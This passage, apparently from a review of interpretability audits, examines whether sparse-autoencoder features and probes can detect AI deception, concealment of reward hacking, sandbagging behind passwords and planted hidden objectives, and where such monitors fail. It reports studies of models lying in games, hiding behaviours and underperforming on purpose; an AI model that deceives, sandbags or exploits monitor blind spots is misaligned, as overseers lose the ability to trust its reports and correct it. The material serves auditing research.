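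They ranked 16,384 features in two ways. One ranking used the size of **w** · **d**ᵢ, which measures how closely a feature's direction matches the probe's weights **w**. The other used the average size of the gradient of the model's margin (the logit for "True" minus the logit for "False") with respect to the feature's strength. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, and the overlap was 11–14% for lists of 16 to 200 features. Two random lists of 100 would share fewer than one feature on average, so the rankings are related, but only weakly.

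The researchers then removed equal numbers of three kinds of features: those that ranked highly on both lists ("shared"), those that ranked highly only for the probe ("probe-only"), and random ones. Removing 16 shared features flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing probe-only features flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Every reply was still a valid "True" or "False".

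Ranking the features on half of the statements and testing them on the other half gave rates of 12.2%, 8.5% and 1.0%. The order held, but the gap between shared and probe-only features was much smaller than the gap between the earlier figures of 27% and 6%.

The comparison with random features is also weak because the researchers did not restrict the random sets to active features. Removing these sets left the model's output probabilities almost unchanged. The 16 features most closely aligned with the probe are a better control. Removing them took away 13.9% of the activation's length, compared with 5.7% for the shared set, but flipped only half as many answers. The size of the edit therefore can't explain the shared features' larger effect.

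The table compares sets of 16 features, averaged over five runs:

| How the researchers chose the features | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment with the probe, combined with strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared between the two rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Alignment with the probe only | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Gradient only | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

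Ranking features only by alignment or only by gradient ignores whether they are active, so it can favour absent features such as "foreign address" in the bank example. When the researchers also accounted for activation strength, they found the most effective set by using the probe. This set also shifted the probe's score the most, so the features a probe detects and the features a model uses can overlap more than the 12% figure suggests.

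The direction of the flips shows that the shared features push the model towards saying "True", whether or not the statement is true. In a run on 800 statements, removing 16 of these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, which means that about 74 of the flips replaced a correct answer and 16 corrected a wrong one. If the features had been making the model deceive, removing them should have raised accuracy. An auditor who looked only at the number of flips might have concluded that the features cause deception.

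The comparison with the other sets of features is stronger evidence that the features are causal than the one-sided pattern, which Tiwari and colleagues also cite. The model had originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" 90 times, so 90 flips spread evenly over all the answers would have changed about 80 "True" answers and 10 "False" ones.

### Repairing a probe's reading

A feature can change a probe's score without changing the model's answer, and some experiments measure only the probe. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained probes on the SAE features of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B to recognise harmful requests. Altering the requests without changing what was being asked, for example by adding an irrelevant sentence or a format wrapper, changed 4.2–9.5% of the probes' classifications.

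For each request, Mei and Ma identified about 20 features that consistently shifted in the same direction when the wording or format changed. Resetting these features to their values on the original request corrected about 72% of the probes' errors on altered requests. But they changed only the probes' inputs and did not put the restored values back into the language model. The result therefore shows which features contributed to the probes' errors, but not whether the model would have treated the requests differently.

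This kind of repair may help an auditor who monitors the bank's model with a probe, for instance if the probe starts to miss refusals after the bank redesigns its form. To find out whether the model uses the same features, the auditor would have to edit the activation itself and count the refusals again.

### A feature that predicts resistance to a false claim

*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested a feature that closely followed the model's choice. The researchers asked three models for advice about social situations in 75 countries and included a false claim about local custom in the prompt. One question asked what a host in Indonesia should do with a wrapped present. The documented custom is to open it later, but the false claim was that people there open gifts immediately. A model resisted the claim if its advice still followed the documented custom. Llama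 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B resisted in about 17% of cases, and Qwen 3.5 27B in 43%.

The researchers then looked for SAE features whose activation just before the model began its answer predicted resistance. They compared answers only within the same country, so a feature that only detected Indonesia could not score well. In Qwen, the best single feature from layer 34 onwards had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.87, close to the 0.91 to 0.92 of a probe on the full activation. The best single features in Llama and Gemma reached only 0.62 and 0.66, compared with 0.78 and 0.83 for probes on the full activation.

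A few features therefore hold most of the information about the decision in only one of the three models. But each model had its own SAE, and those for Llama and Gemma reconstructed the activations poorly, so the difference may be partly due to the SAEs.

When the prompt made a false claim, the Qwen feature at layer 34 was active on 89% of the answers that resisted the claim and 37% of those that did not. When the claim was true, the feature was active on 65% of the answers that departed from it and 17% of those that followed it. The feature therefore tracks whether the model is about to depart from the claim, rather than whether the claim is false. It meets the first part of the test for a decision variable because it varies with the model's choice while the task stays the same.

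To check the second part, the researchers set the feature to zero or to a high value from its observed range at every token after the user's message. They did the same with a random feature from the same layer. The table gives the share of 200 answers that resisted the false claim:

| Intervention | Feature active when Qwen resists | Random feature |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.2% | 46.2% |
| Switched off | 46.2% | 46.0% |
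| Switched on | 49.5% | 46.0% |
| Switched on at three times the value | 49.5% | 44.8% |

Switching the feature on raised resistance by 3.5 percentage points more than switching on the random feature (95% interval 0 to 7). Tripling the feature's value did not raise resistance further. A second feature, active when Qwen follows the claim, had no clear effect either. Although the first feature predicts resistance well, switching it on changes at most a few answers in a hundred.

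Arif and colleagues note that the interventions changed the wording of at least 83% of the answers, so the edits did affect the output. This is a weak test, because one different word early in an answer can change everything after it. Two other interventions give better evidence that the experiment could have detected a large effect. Replacing the activations on the false claim with an average taken from the rest of the scenario, starting at layer 24, raised Qwen's resistance from 47.0% to 76.5%. In Llama, preventing eight attention heads from reading the claim raised resistance from 18.0% to 46.5%, while blocking eight random heads in the same layers raised it only to 20.5%.

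These interventions remove the claim itself, so they have more effect than changing one feature. They also suggest why the feature has so little control. When the claim's activations were replaced only after layer 36, Qwen's resistance rose by just 7.5 points, so most of the claim's influence had already passed to other tokens. A feature at layer 34 may therefore appear when the decision is already largely made. The researchers conclude that many directions carry the response by then and that the feature only reflects it. They changed one feature at a time, so a group of features might have had more control.

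### When removing a feature changes nothing

A model can use a feature even if removing it doesn't change the answer. In a preliminary check for *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas that language models adopt, removing a single feature rarely changed behaviour that the researchers already knew was tied to it.

One possible reason is that other parts of the model do the same job. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-studied example in GPT-2 small, on the same name-completion task as the "keys" audit. Three attention heads help write the correct name. The margin between the correct name and the wrong one is 2.57, and removing all three heads lowers it by only 0.28 because eight other heads compensate. Removing both groups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

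Gong and colleagues look for such backups by measuring the effect of removing each component, first from the intact model and then after the main components have been removed. They identify a component as a backup if its effect is larger the second time. This method ranked the eight known backups above other heads with an AUC of 0.94, while the best method that used only the intact model reached 0.67. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component until the main one is removed.

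In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that many apparent backups are already active before any ablation. They studied models that judge statements true or false, and found later neurons that work against the correct answer in the normal model. One such neuron in Gemma 2 9B contributed −2.1 to the margin for the correct answer. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the signal from the main neurons, its contribution rose to +3.9. Within the normal range, the change was nearly linear, with no point at which the neuron switched on. Of 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 52 opposed the main signal in this way and 16 reinforced it. Both studies concern neurons and attention heads, not SAE features, but an ablated feature's effect passes through the same kinds of component.

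The SAE's features may also fail to capture the signal. Tiwari and colleagues tried their method on a probe that detects when Qwen3 8B writes code that passes the visible tests by hardcoding the answers. The SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's score, and the rest was in the reconstruction error. Ablating 50 selected features flipped 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction, but only 2.1% on the real activation. An auditor who kept the reconstruction error in place, as the procedure requires, would see almost no effect and might wrongly conclude that the model has no such signal. Checking how much of a probe's score survives reconstruction takes little work and should come before any ablation.

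Finally, the auditor may have edited too little of the model. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) set a known refusal direction to zero at one layer and one token, which lowered the refusal rate by 5 percentage points. Removing the same direction at every layer and token lowered it by 45 points.

### Removing features together

Several of these problems are reasons to remove features in groups. Suppose two features in the bank's model both record a missed payment, and either is enough to keep the margin at 2 in favour of refusal. Without both, the margin is −1 and the model approves the loan. Removing either feature alone doesn't change the margin, so the individual effects add up to zero, even though removing both lowers the margin by 3.

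*Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* measures how often such interactions matter. For each prompt, the researchers took the 16 strongest features and removed hundreds of combinations of them, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. They used some of the combinations to estimate each feature's effect, then predicted the effect of each remaining combination by adding the estimates for the features it removed. The experiment covered three models and six tasks, including copying, recalling facts and making verbs agree with their subjects.

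Summing the effects of individual features predicted their combined effect well, with an average rank correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual effects. Including an extra term for each pair of features raised the correlation to 0.996. These interactions mattered much more in the same study's steering experiment, where summing the individual effects left about 64% of the variation in the model's response unexplained.

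The good result for ablation applies to the strongest features on each prompt, and an auditor's candidates may be much weaker. In the lottery experiment discussed earlier, the strongest features mainly described the task. The ablation experiment also never removed features outside the 16, so a backup among them would not affect the result. Testing pairs is still practical for a short list of candidates, because 16 features require 16 single ablations and 120 pair ablations.

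Removing larger groups of features can also hide an effect. When Tiwari and colleagues removed their shared features cumulatively, starting with the highest-ranked, the share of flipped answers rose to 31% at 96 features but fell to 10% at 126, because removing the last 30 pushed the margin the other way, cancelling much of the earlier effect. An auditor who tested only the full set would have missed most of the effect. Auditors can avoid this by removing features in stages and grouping those that push the decision in the same direction.

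### When adding a feature changes the answer

*Many Are My Names* uses steering instead of ablation because ablation can miss a feature's role when other features carry the same information. Adding the feature's direction can still produce a visible effect. But strong steering may change the model's behavior through a mechanism it doesn't normally use.

Che and Li examined a feature in Gemma 2 2B that tends to be active when a question names a person, film or other entity the model knows nothing about. Earlier researchers found that steering with this feature makes the model decline to answer. Che and Li reproduced the effect on 400 questions about unknown entities, where steering raised the share the model declined to answer from 33% to 79%.

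They then set the feature to chosen strengths at the last token of the entity's name. A value near the top of its normal range raised the share by only 1.5 percentage points, within sampling error. The much higher value that the original steering produces raised it by 12 points. The original method also edits later tokens, which is probably why its effect was larger still. The feature can make the model decline to answer, but mainly at strengths it did not reach on any unedited prompt.

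To measure what a feature does at its normal strength, Che and Li used matched pairs of questions, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. Let *B*₀ and *B*₁ be the rates at which the model declines to answer the known and unknown questions. Installation copies the feature's value from the unknown question into the known one, and removal does the opposite. If the resulting rates are *B*₀′ and *B*₁′, the feature's share of the difference is

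$$\rho_{\text{install}}=\frac{B_0'-B_0}{B_1-B_0},\qquad \rho_{\text{remove}}=\frac{B_1-B_1'}{B_1-B_0}$$

A value of 1 means that the edit accounts for the whole difference. Che and Li compared the feature with a "known–unknown" direction, the difference between a model's average activations on the two kinds of entity. As a test case that ought to succeed, they used 147 grammar features from the work on sparse feature circuits, which help a small model choose between verbs such as "is" and "are":

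| What the researchers edited | Installation | Removal |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature, Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Known–unknown direction, Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Known–unknown direction, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| 147 grammar features, Pythia 70M | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The grammar features show that SAE features can pass both the removal test and the copying test, at least as a large group in a very small model. The unknown-entity feature accounts for little of the difference in either test, and neither score is clearly above zero. In Llama, copying the direction's value into a question about a known entity makes the model decline almost as often as it does for an unknown one, but removing the direction has little effect. Other parts of the model could be compensating for the removal, so a low removal score doesn't prove that the model ignores the direction.

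Ablation can also push a feature outside its normal range. Suppose a feature in the bank's model has a strength of 6 on a refused application and 4 on a similar approved one. Setting it to zero changes it by 6, three times the difference between the two applications. Ahmad and colleagues use a scale where 1 is the original value and −1 is the value from the matching prompt, and they found a straight-line response only between those points. Zero strength lies at −5 on that scale. If zeroing the feature reverses the refusal, the cause may be the loss of something that both applications share. Setting the feature to 4 instead tests whether the difference in its strength between the two applications affects the decision.

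Adding a feature and removing it test different things, even at a suitable strength. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports five cases in which a feature clearly passed one test and had no effect in the other. Steering results also depend on the strength chosen. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), some features had no visible effect until the steering coefficient reached 10 or more, and one labelled as mentions of tennis produced text about other sports.

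An auditor of the bank's model could apply Che and Li's tests to pairs of similar applications with different outcomes. Suppose in 100 such pairs, copying the feature's value from the approved application into the refused one turns 40 refusals into approvals, while copying the value of a random active feature turns 2. The feature would account for about 40% of the difference in decisions at strengths the model actually produces. Copying the feature's value from the refused application into the approved one would show whether the feature is also enough to make the model refuse.

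## Audits for lying and deliberate underperformance

An auditor who copies a feature's value from one loan application to another can easily check the outcome, because the model writes either "approve" or "refuse". A lie is harder to recognise, because a false explanation for a refusal can read exactly like an honest one. Auditors would therefore especially like to find a feature that is active when a model deceives.

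Many SAEs have features labelled "deception", but such a feature might track the model's own deception or only respond to text about deceit, such as a news report on fraud. The bank's model could write an honest letter about fraud, or lie about a refusal without using any words connected with deceit.

### Lies with no active "deception" feature

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) gave 38 models a made-up transcript of a party game. The model is the secret leader of one side and wins if the players elect it president. In the sixth round, the other players ask it directly which side it is on. The rules forbid lying but nobody enforces them, and the prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly and care only about winning. Every model lied at least once, though the number of trials per model ranged from 2 to 30. Grok 3 lied in only 2 of its 10 trials.

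The researchers also examined Gemma 2's features during such lies, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs from Google. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" were inactive in most of the lies. Only one feature, labelled "secrecy in interactions", was reliably active. The game's rules describe secret loyalties and hidden roles, so this feature might have been just as active if the model had told the truth.

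Bluffing is a normal move in such a game, so a model may represent it as play rather than betrayal. That can't fully explain the inactive features, because they were also mostly inactive in selected examples from another test, in which a model acting as a stock trader hides its insider trading.

In Llama 3.3 70B, the researchers turned more than 100 features with deception-related labels down to their minimum, and the model kept lying about its side. The same tool could stop the model from mentioning bananas. This comparison has limited value because a feature for bananas can promote particular words, while the lie "I am a Snail" differs from the honest answer only in the name of an animal. Other features may also carry the same information as the one an auditor turns down. The result is good evidence that an auditor can't use these labels to find a simple way to make the model honest, but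 weaker evidence that the features play no part in lying.

A further experiment used 149 insider-trading prompts. DeLeeuw and colleagues compared cases in which the model made the illegal trade with cases in which it refused, and ranked features by the difference in average activation. The top four had these labels:

- quantity fields in structured data
- securities market regulation
- financial trading transactions
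- trade execution code patterns

The researchers suggest that the SAE captures patterns of ethical decision-making. The labels fit a simpler explanation, that the features detect the subject and format of a trade order. The two groups also separated similarly with SAEs for Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which the researchers take as a sign of a robust representation. But they report the responses of only the larger model. If the smaller model's features separate the larger model's decisions, the difference between the groups may simply be in the text.

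### A detector built from 1,598 features

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) had much more success with deception labels. Their dataset contains 65,000 pairs of answers, one truthful and one that contradicts information in the prompt. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident, while the deceptive one denies any incident.

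A logistic regression trained on 1,598 SAE features of Llama 3.1 8B separated deceptive from truthful answers with an AUC of 0.903. The features were those whose labels matched a list of words related to deception, and the regression used each feature's highest, lowest and average strength over the answer. A detector trained on the raw activations reached 0.993. It also did better with only 300 labelled examples, when a preselected set of features might have been expected to help most.

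An AUC of 0.903 doesn't contradict the inactive features in the game, because a detector can combine many weak signals. If *n* independent features each separate lies from honest answers with an effect size *d*, and their strengths follow bell curves of equal width, the best combination has an effect size of

$$d_{\mathrm{combined}}=d\sqrt{n}$$

If features were independent and normally distributed, one with a *d* of 0.2 would have an AUC of only 0.56, but 84 of them together would have a *d* of about 1.8 and an AUC of 0.90. Real features are neither, but the calculation shows why an auditor who checked a few of them during one lie might see nothing, even though the full detector works well.

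The labels may also have contributed less than the selection suggests. The search words include "Truth", "Honest", "Evidence", "Accurate" and "Admit", so some of the features probably respond to honest disclosure. They also include word stems such as "Integrit", which suggests that the search matched parts of words. If so, "lying" would have matched labels containing "applying" or "underlying". Comparing the detector with one built from 1,598 randomly chosen features would show how much the labels matter.

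Finally, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the answers, and Llama only read them. The detector therefore recognises answers that contradict their context, rather than signs that Llama is about to deceive someone. It may also use tone, since many truthful answers in this dataset admit to a problem and many deceptive ones are reassuring.

One example suggests that the raw-activation detector responds to more than tone. When Cundy and Gleave reworded a false claim of independent verification to deny that there had been any, the detector's estimated probability of a lie fell from above 0.9999 to almost zero. They did not report this test for the SAE detector.

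### Concealing and confessing answers

A small study by one independent researcher looked for features linked to concealment in a public replica of the planted-behaviour model from Anthropic's auditing game. The replica is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that learned to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers and to hide this. The researcher used 3,573 prompts, each with one answer that conceals the behaviour and one that confesses it. Of 65,536 features, 43 were significantly more active on the concealing answers after correction for multiple tests. The exact count is doubtful because one of the five example features has a *p*-value about six times the stated threshold.

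One of these features often activated on praise such as "That's an excellent question", and another on stock phrases such as "As an AI language model". Both are common ways to avoid a question, but they also occur in honest answers. The researcher gave the model each answer without the question and recorded the activations as the model read it. The features therefore describe the text of an evasive answer, and may have little to do with how the model decides to evade a question.

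The difference disappeared when the researcher averaged over whole conversations instead of answers alone. The researcher concludes that the signal is localised in the answer, but the method could also explain the loss. If the answer makes up a tenth of the conversation, averaging over everything shrinks the difference to about a tenth of its size. The statistical test also treated the two answers to each prompt as unrelated, so it counted the large variation between prompts as noise. A paired test would cancel that variation by comparing answers to the same prompt.

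A follow-up traced four features through the model's training. The table gives each feature's average strength on concealing answers minus its average on confessing ones, along with the earlier study's figures for the original Llama:

| Feature | Original Llama | After reading about the flaws | After learning to exploit them | After learning to resist questioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53,054 (praise) | 0.0200 | −0.0002 | −0.0046 | 0.0398 |
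| 6,725 (stock phrases) | 0.0015 | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | 0.0122 |
| 33,404 | about 0 | 0.0493 | 0.0045 | 0.0168 |
| 57,634 | 0.0283 | −0.0173 | −0.0369 | 0.0171 |

The researcher concludes that the first two features became associated with concealment only in the last stage. The figures support this for feature 6,725. But feature 53,054 already separated the answers in the original Llama, which had no such behaviour to hide. That difference later disappeared and then returned. The pairs also appear to come from the training data for the last stage, in which the model learned to prefer the concealing answers, so the features may partly mark text that the model has learned to produce. The researcher did not ablate or steer any of the features, and describes the results as correlations.

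### Suspicious features in an innocent model

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, such as failing a test to hide a dangerous ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) describes an exercise in which one team trained five models and a second team, the auditors, had to find the sandbaggers. The sandbagging models did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The auditors classified one of the five models correctly, and two once they were allowed to train the models themselves.

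The researchers didn't use SAEs during the game because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, when they knew which models were sandbagging, they applied an existing SAE for Llama 3.3 70B to the two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, which the first team had made from that model. Some of the most active features had labels related to programming errors, hedging and refusal. Such features were less common in the original Llama, where more of the top features concerned the task itself, such as step-by-step mathematical reasoning.

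Such labels may not show that a model is making mistakes on purpose. The first team had trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model, so Cedar's answers contained more errors. A feature that detects errors in text might be just as active on the weaker model's honest work.

The risk is clearer with the original Llama, because an auditor who relied on a feature's label could have wrongly accused the model. Its most active feature on the tests was labelled "The assistant explaining why it cannot fulfil an unethical request", although the tests contained no explicit refusals. The feature wasn't among the top 20 on ordinary chats, so comparing tests with chats would have made it look even more suspicious.

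The researchers also examined feature 17,006, labelled "The assistant acknowledging potential for incorrect information". The gap between this feature's values on tests and on ordinary chats was larger in Cedar than in the original Llama or in Cedar with the password, mainly because Cedar's values on the chats were unusually low. The feature looked more active on the tests only after the researchers shifted Cedar's values up so that the models' medians on the chats matched. Its strength was only weakly related to the amount of sandbagging, and it wasn't among Cedar's most active features. The auditors could not have made this comparison during the game because they had no access to the original Llama or the password.

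Taylor and colleagues say they are "largely divided" on whether SAEs would have helped. They did not test whether ablating or steering the suspicious features changed performance, but they recommend doing so in future work. The password would make such a test easier, because the same model can answer the same question with and without sandbagging. The comparison prompts should include a wrong password of the same length, since otherwise a feature might respond only to the extra text.

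The most effective method in the exercise was training the model on a single correct answer to a test question, which didn't require interpreting any features. This restored every sandbagging model's full performance on that test. It also improved some models that weren't sandbagging, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for proving that it had occurred.

### When the truth and the answer coincide

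Suppose the bank's model gives each rejected applicant a reason. When the model is honest, the stated reason is the actual one, so a feature that is active whenever low income is the actual reason is also active whenever the model is about to write "low income". An auditor can tell which of the two the feature tracks only from cases where the model rejects an applicant for one reason and states another.

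Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this complete overlap "perfect aliasing" and demonstrates it with a simple game. The prompt states a secret value, either 0 or 1, and the user is an ally or a rival. The model should tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite:

| User | True value | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
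| Rival | 1 | 0 |

On the ally prompts, a probe for the truth and a probe for the prescribed answer receive exactly the same labels, so training produces the same probe. On the rival prompts the labels are opposites, which means that the probe's two scores must add up to one:

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{truth}}+\mathrm{AUC}_{\mathrm{answer}}=1$$

If the probe follows the answer, its AUC for the truth falls towards zero on the rival prompts. An auditor might then wrongly conclude that the model has stopped representing the truth.

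Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to every rival. At the last layer, a probe fitted only on ally prompts had an average AUC of 0.006 for the truth on rival prompts. A probe fitted on both kinds of prompt reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the activations did contain the information. The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so the improvement may not come only from separating the labels.

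Since the prompt states the value, the successful probe may have been reading a copy of the input. In a harder version, the model had to work out the value by comparing two numbers. The probe was at chance up to layer 16 and accurate only later, which suggests that it wasn't simply reading a copied token. But the models lied less reliably in this version. At the layers and strengths tested, adding the successful probe's direction to the activations of the model that lied to every rival made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. As in the earlier truth-probe ablations, being able to read the truth from a model's activations doesn't show that the model's answer depends on it.

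Checking a probe on more honest answers does not show whether it follows the truth or the model's answer. Jayabahu found two probes for Llama 3.1 8B that were both perfect on honest answers to the same prompts. On the same rival prompts, one had an AUC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. These experiments used probes, but the problem applies to SAE features too. An auditor who uses honest answers to pick the feature that best separates true from false cannot tell whether it will follow the truth or the model's answer when the model lies.

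Honest and deceptive answers can also differ in the prompts that produced them. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge factual statements under instructions to be honest or deceptive. In Llama 3.1 8B, some features, which the researchers call "deception-associated features", were strongly active under one instruction and almost off under the other. But the deceptive prompt contains the words "dishonest", "deceptive" and "incorrectly", so a feature's activity could change because it detects the instruction.

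Llama did not always answer falsely when told to deceive, which makes it possible to check whether a feature follows the instruction or the lie. On statements containing "not", Llama was right 92.9% of the time when told to be honest and 32.4% of the time when told to deceive, so it must have answered at least 25% of the statements correctly both times (92.9 + 32.4 − 100). If a feature changes as much between the two instructions on those statements as it does on statements where Llama lied, it follows the instruction and not the lie. Long and colleagues did not intervene on the features, so the features' role in producing the answers is also unknown.

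### False statements that are not lies

Even if a feature separates true answers from false ones, it may still not track lying, because people and models say false things for many other reasons. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested two existing deception probes for Llama 3.3 70B on answers that deceive nobody. One probe came from pairs of honest and dishonest instructions, and the other from role-playing scenarios. The table shows how often the probes wrongly classified the answers as deceptive:

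| Kind of answer | Example | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | Calling the Mona Lisa "utterly-unknown" | 87–100% |
| "Wrong answers only" game | Describing the Eiffel Tower as a trellis for dancing vines | 87–100% |
| Recital | An actor rehearses a student's false excuse | 87–100% |
| Medieval peasant | The human eye can see evil spirits | 4% and 96% |
| Visiting alien | Naming Earth's largest country | Below 36% |
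| Paraphrase or translation | Rewording someone else's lie | Below 36% |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that the probes react to role play, false statements or the topic of deception, and can't distinguish a lie from a harmless line in a script. The low rates also need careful interpretation. In the published alien example, the character correctly names Russia, so there is no false statement to detect. In the paraphrase and translation examples, the model adds honest remarks about its work, and averaging the probe's score over the whole answer may have hidden a higher score on the quoted lie.

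The results cover two probes on one model and don't show how SAE features would behave. But an auditor can run the same test on a "deception" feature, which would usefully supplement the party game. A feature that is active on sarcasm and recitals but not on bluffs would be a poor lie detector. The auditor should first decide whether a bluff counts as a lie, because the game's rules forbid lying but its prompt practically requires it.

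### What a sound test set must contain

The set has to vary the truth and the answer independently. Suppose the auditor has established why the bank's model refused each applicant by changing one item of the application at a time. The four basic cases are:

| Actual reason | Stated reason | Honest? | Feature for actual reason "income" | Feature for writing "income" | Feature for lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
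| Income | Income | Yes | On | On | Off |
| Missed payment | Missed payment | Yes | Off | Off | Off |
| Missed payment | Income | No | Off | On | On |
| Income | Missed payment | No | On | Off | On |

The features for the actual and the stated reason look identical in the first two rows. With only the first and third rows, the feature for the actual reason looks like an honesty feature, because it is on when the model is honest and off when it lies. The first three rows together are enough to tell the three features apart. The fourth row shows whether a feature that seems to track lying responds to both lies or only to the false claim about income.

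The auditor should report results separately for each true answer. In two of Jayabahu's experiments, the model gave every rival the same answer regardless of the truth. That answer was wrong about half the time, which would look like frequent lying to an auditor who counted only false answers.

The audited model should write the answers itself, with the same instructions for the honest and dishonest cases. If it only reads another model's lies, as in the study by Cundy and Gleave, the test measures how well its features recognise deception in text. The auditor also needs evidence that the model knows the truth, since otherwise a false answer could be a mistake. One way to get this evidence is to ask the same question when the model has no reason to lie. For sandbagging, the equivalent control is a set of questions that the model can't answer even when it tries.

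Existing datasets can fail this requirement. Gupta and colleagues checked DeceptionBench, a set of 150 scenarios for testing deception, and found that 27 had at least one prompt that left out the fact the model was supposed to lie about. In one, the user asks the model to present a certificate for a charitable donation, but the prompt doesn't include the fact that the donation never took place. A model that presents the certificate counts as deceptive even though it was never given that information.

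The honest cases should also include text that resembles lying. For the bank's model, this text could be a letter warning a customer about fraud, a translation of a false statement, a sarcastic remark and a script for staff training. The honest cases should match the lies in length and tone as closely as possible. Running the same cases through a model with no known tendency to lie or sandbag would help identify misleading labels, like the one on the refusal feature in the original Llama.

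Lies may be rare in ordinary use, so an audit needs enough honest cases to measure a low false-alarm rate. With 300 training examples, Cundy and Gleave's raw-activation detector caught 80% of lies and wrongly flagged 5% of truthful answers. If 100 of 10,000 explanations from the bank's model were lies, a detector with those rates would flag 80 lies and 495 honest explanations, so 14% of its warnings would be correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise that share to 89% if the detector still caught 80% of the lies. The auditor would need about 3,000 honest cases without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 0.1%.

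## Audits of models with a planted hidden behaviour

To measure how often an audit catches a misbehaving model, and how often it wrongly flags a normal one, researchers need models whose behaviour they already know. Usually, one team trains a model to have a particular hidden behaviour, and other people or AI agents try to find out what it is. Many papers call such a model a "model organism", by analogy with the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

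Researchers who plant a behaviour can check an auditor's answer against what they trained the model to do, but planting it doesn't tell them which features the model uses. Suppose they train the bank's model to refuse applicants from certain postcodes. The trained model might rely on a feature for the postcode or on one for low house prices. An auditor who reports the postcode rule is marked correct in both cases, even if the feature that suggested the rule played no part in the refusals. The score measures whether a readout helps someone find a behaviour, and it still takes an intervention to show that a feature is a decision variable.

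### Anthropic's auditing game

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the best-known audit of this kind. Anthropic invented 52 flaws in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training in imitation of human judges. One invented flaw was giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. Anthropic used model-written documents to teach Claude 3.5 Haiku that these flaws were real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited flaws it had not been trained to exploit. The 52 behaviours have nothing in common except that the model was taught that they earn high scores, so Anthropic concluded that the model was pursuing high scores. Anthropic also trained the model never to reveal this goal.

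Four teams received the model without knowing how Anthropic had trained it. After an open-ended investigation, they learned of one odd behaviour and had to explain its cause and list the other behaviours with the same cause. Three teams succeeded, and the key step for them was finding the few training documents that described the flaws. The fourth team had no access to the training data and failed. The teams' access to the model also varied, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the four.

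The fastest successful audit took one researcher 90 minutes with an SAE. The team gave the model sentences such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the active features until they found one that was strongest on training passages about reward-model flaws. The sentence and the passages are both about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, so the feature may have responded to the topic of the prompt rather than revealed knowledge that the model was hiding. Anthropic checked this with a semantic search, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query. Searching with the same sentence found those passages just as well, without using the audited model's activations.

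The SAE had a clearer advantage over semantic search on a different prompt, where the model added chocolate to an omelette recipe. A semantic search with the recipe as the query returns other recipes, but the SAE showed features for reward-model flaws alongside the expected cooking features. Anthropic switched the reward-model features on and off and concluded that they caused the model to add the chocolate. Switching them on is the stronger test, because an edit that merely disrupts the model could remove an odd habit but would be unlikely to produce this one.

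This success depended on which text the SAE was trained on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, cite earlier work in which AI agents repeated the audit. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model and failed with one trained without the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own SAE on general text. It had features for individual flaws, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of reward-model bias. It did not reliably help the agents in any version of the task.

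If a company auditing its own model trained the SAE on all of the model's training data, the SAE might still not learn a feature for a small set of harmful documents among so many, because SAE training favours common properties. The company could emphasise those documents in SAE training only if it already knew which they were, and then it would not need the SAE to find them.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

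A study with four human teams and one model can't show which tools work in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent and planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and inventing citations. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, one of which also penalised confessions directly. These combinations gave 56 models.

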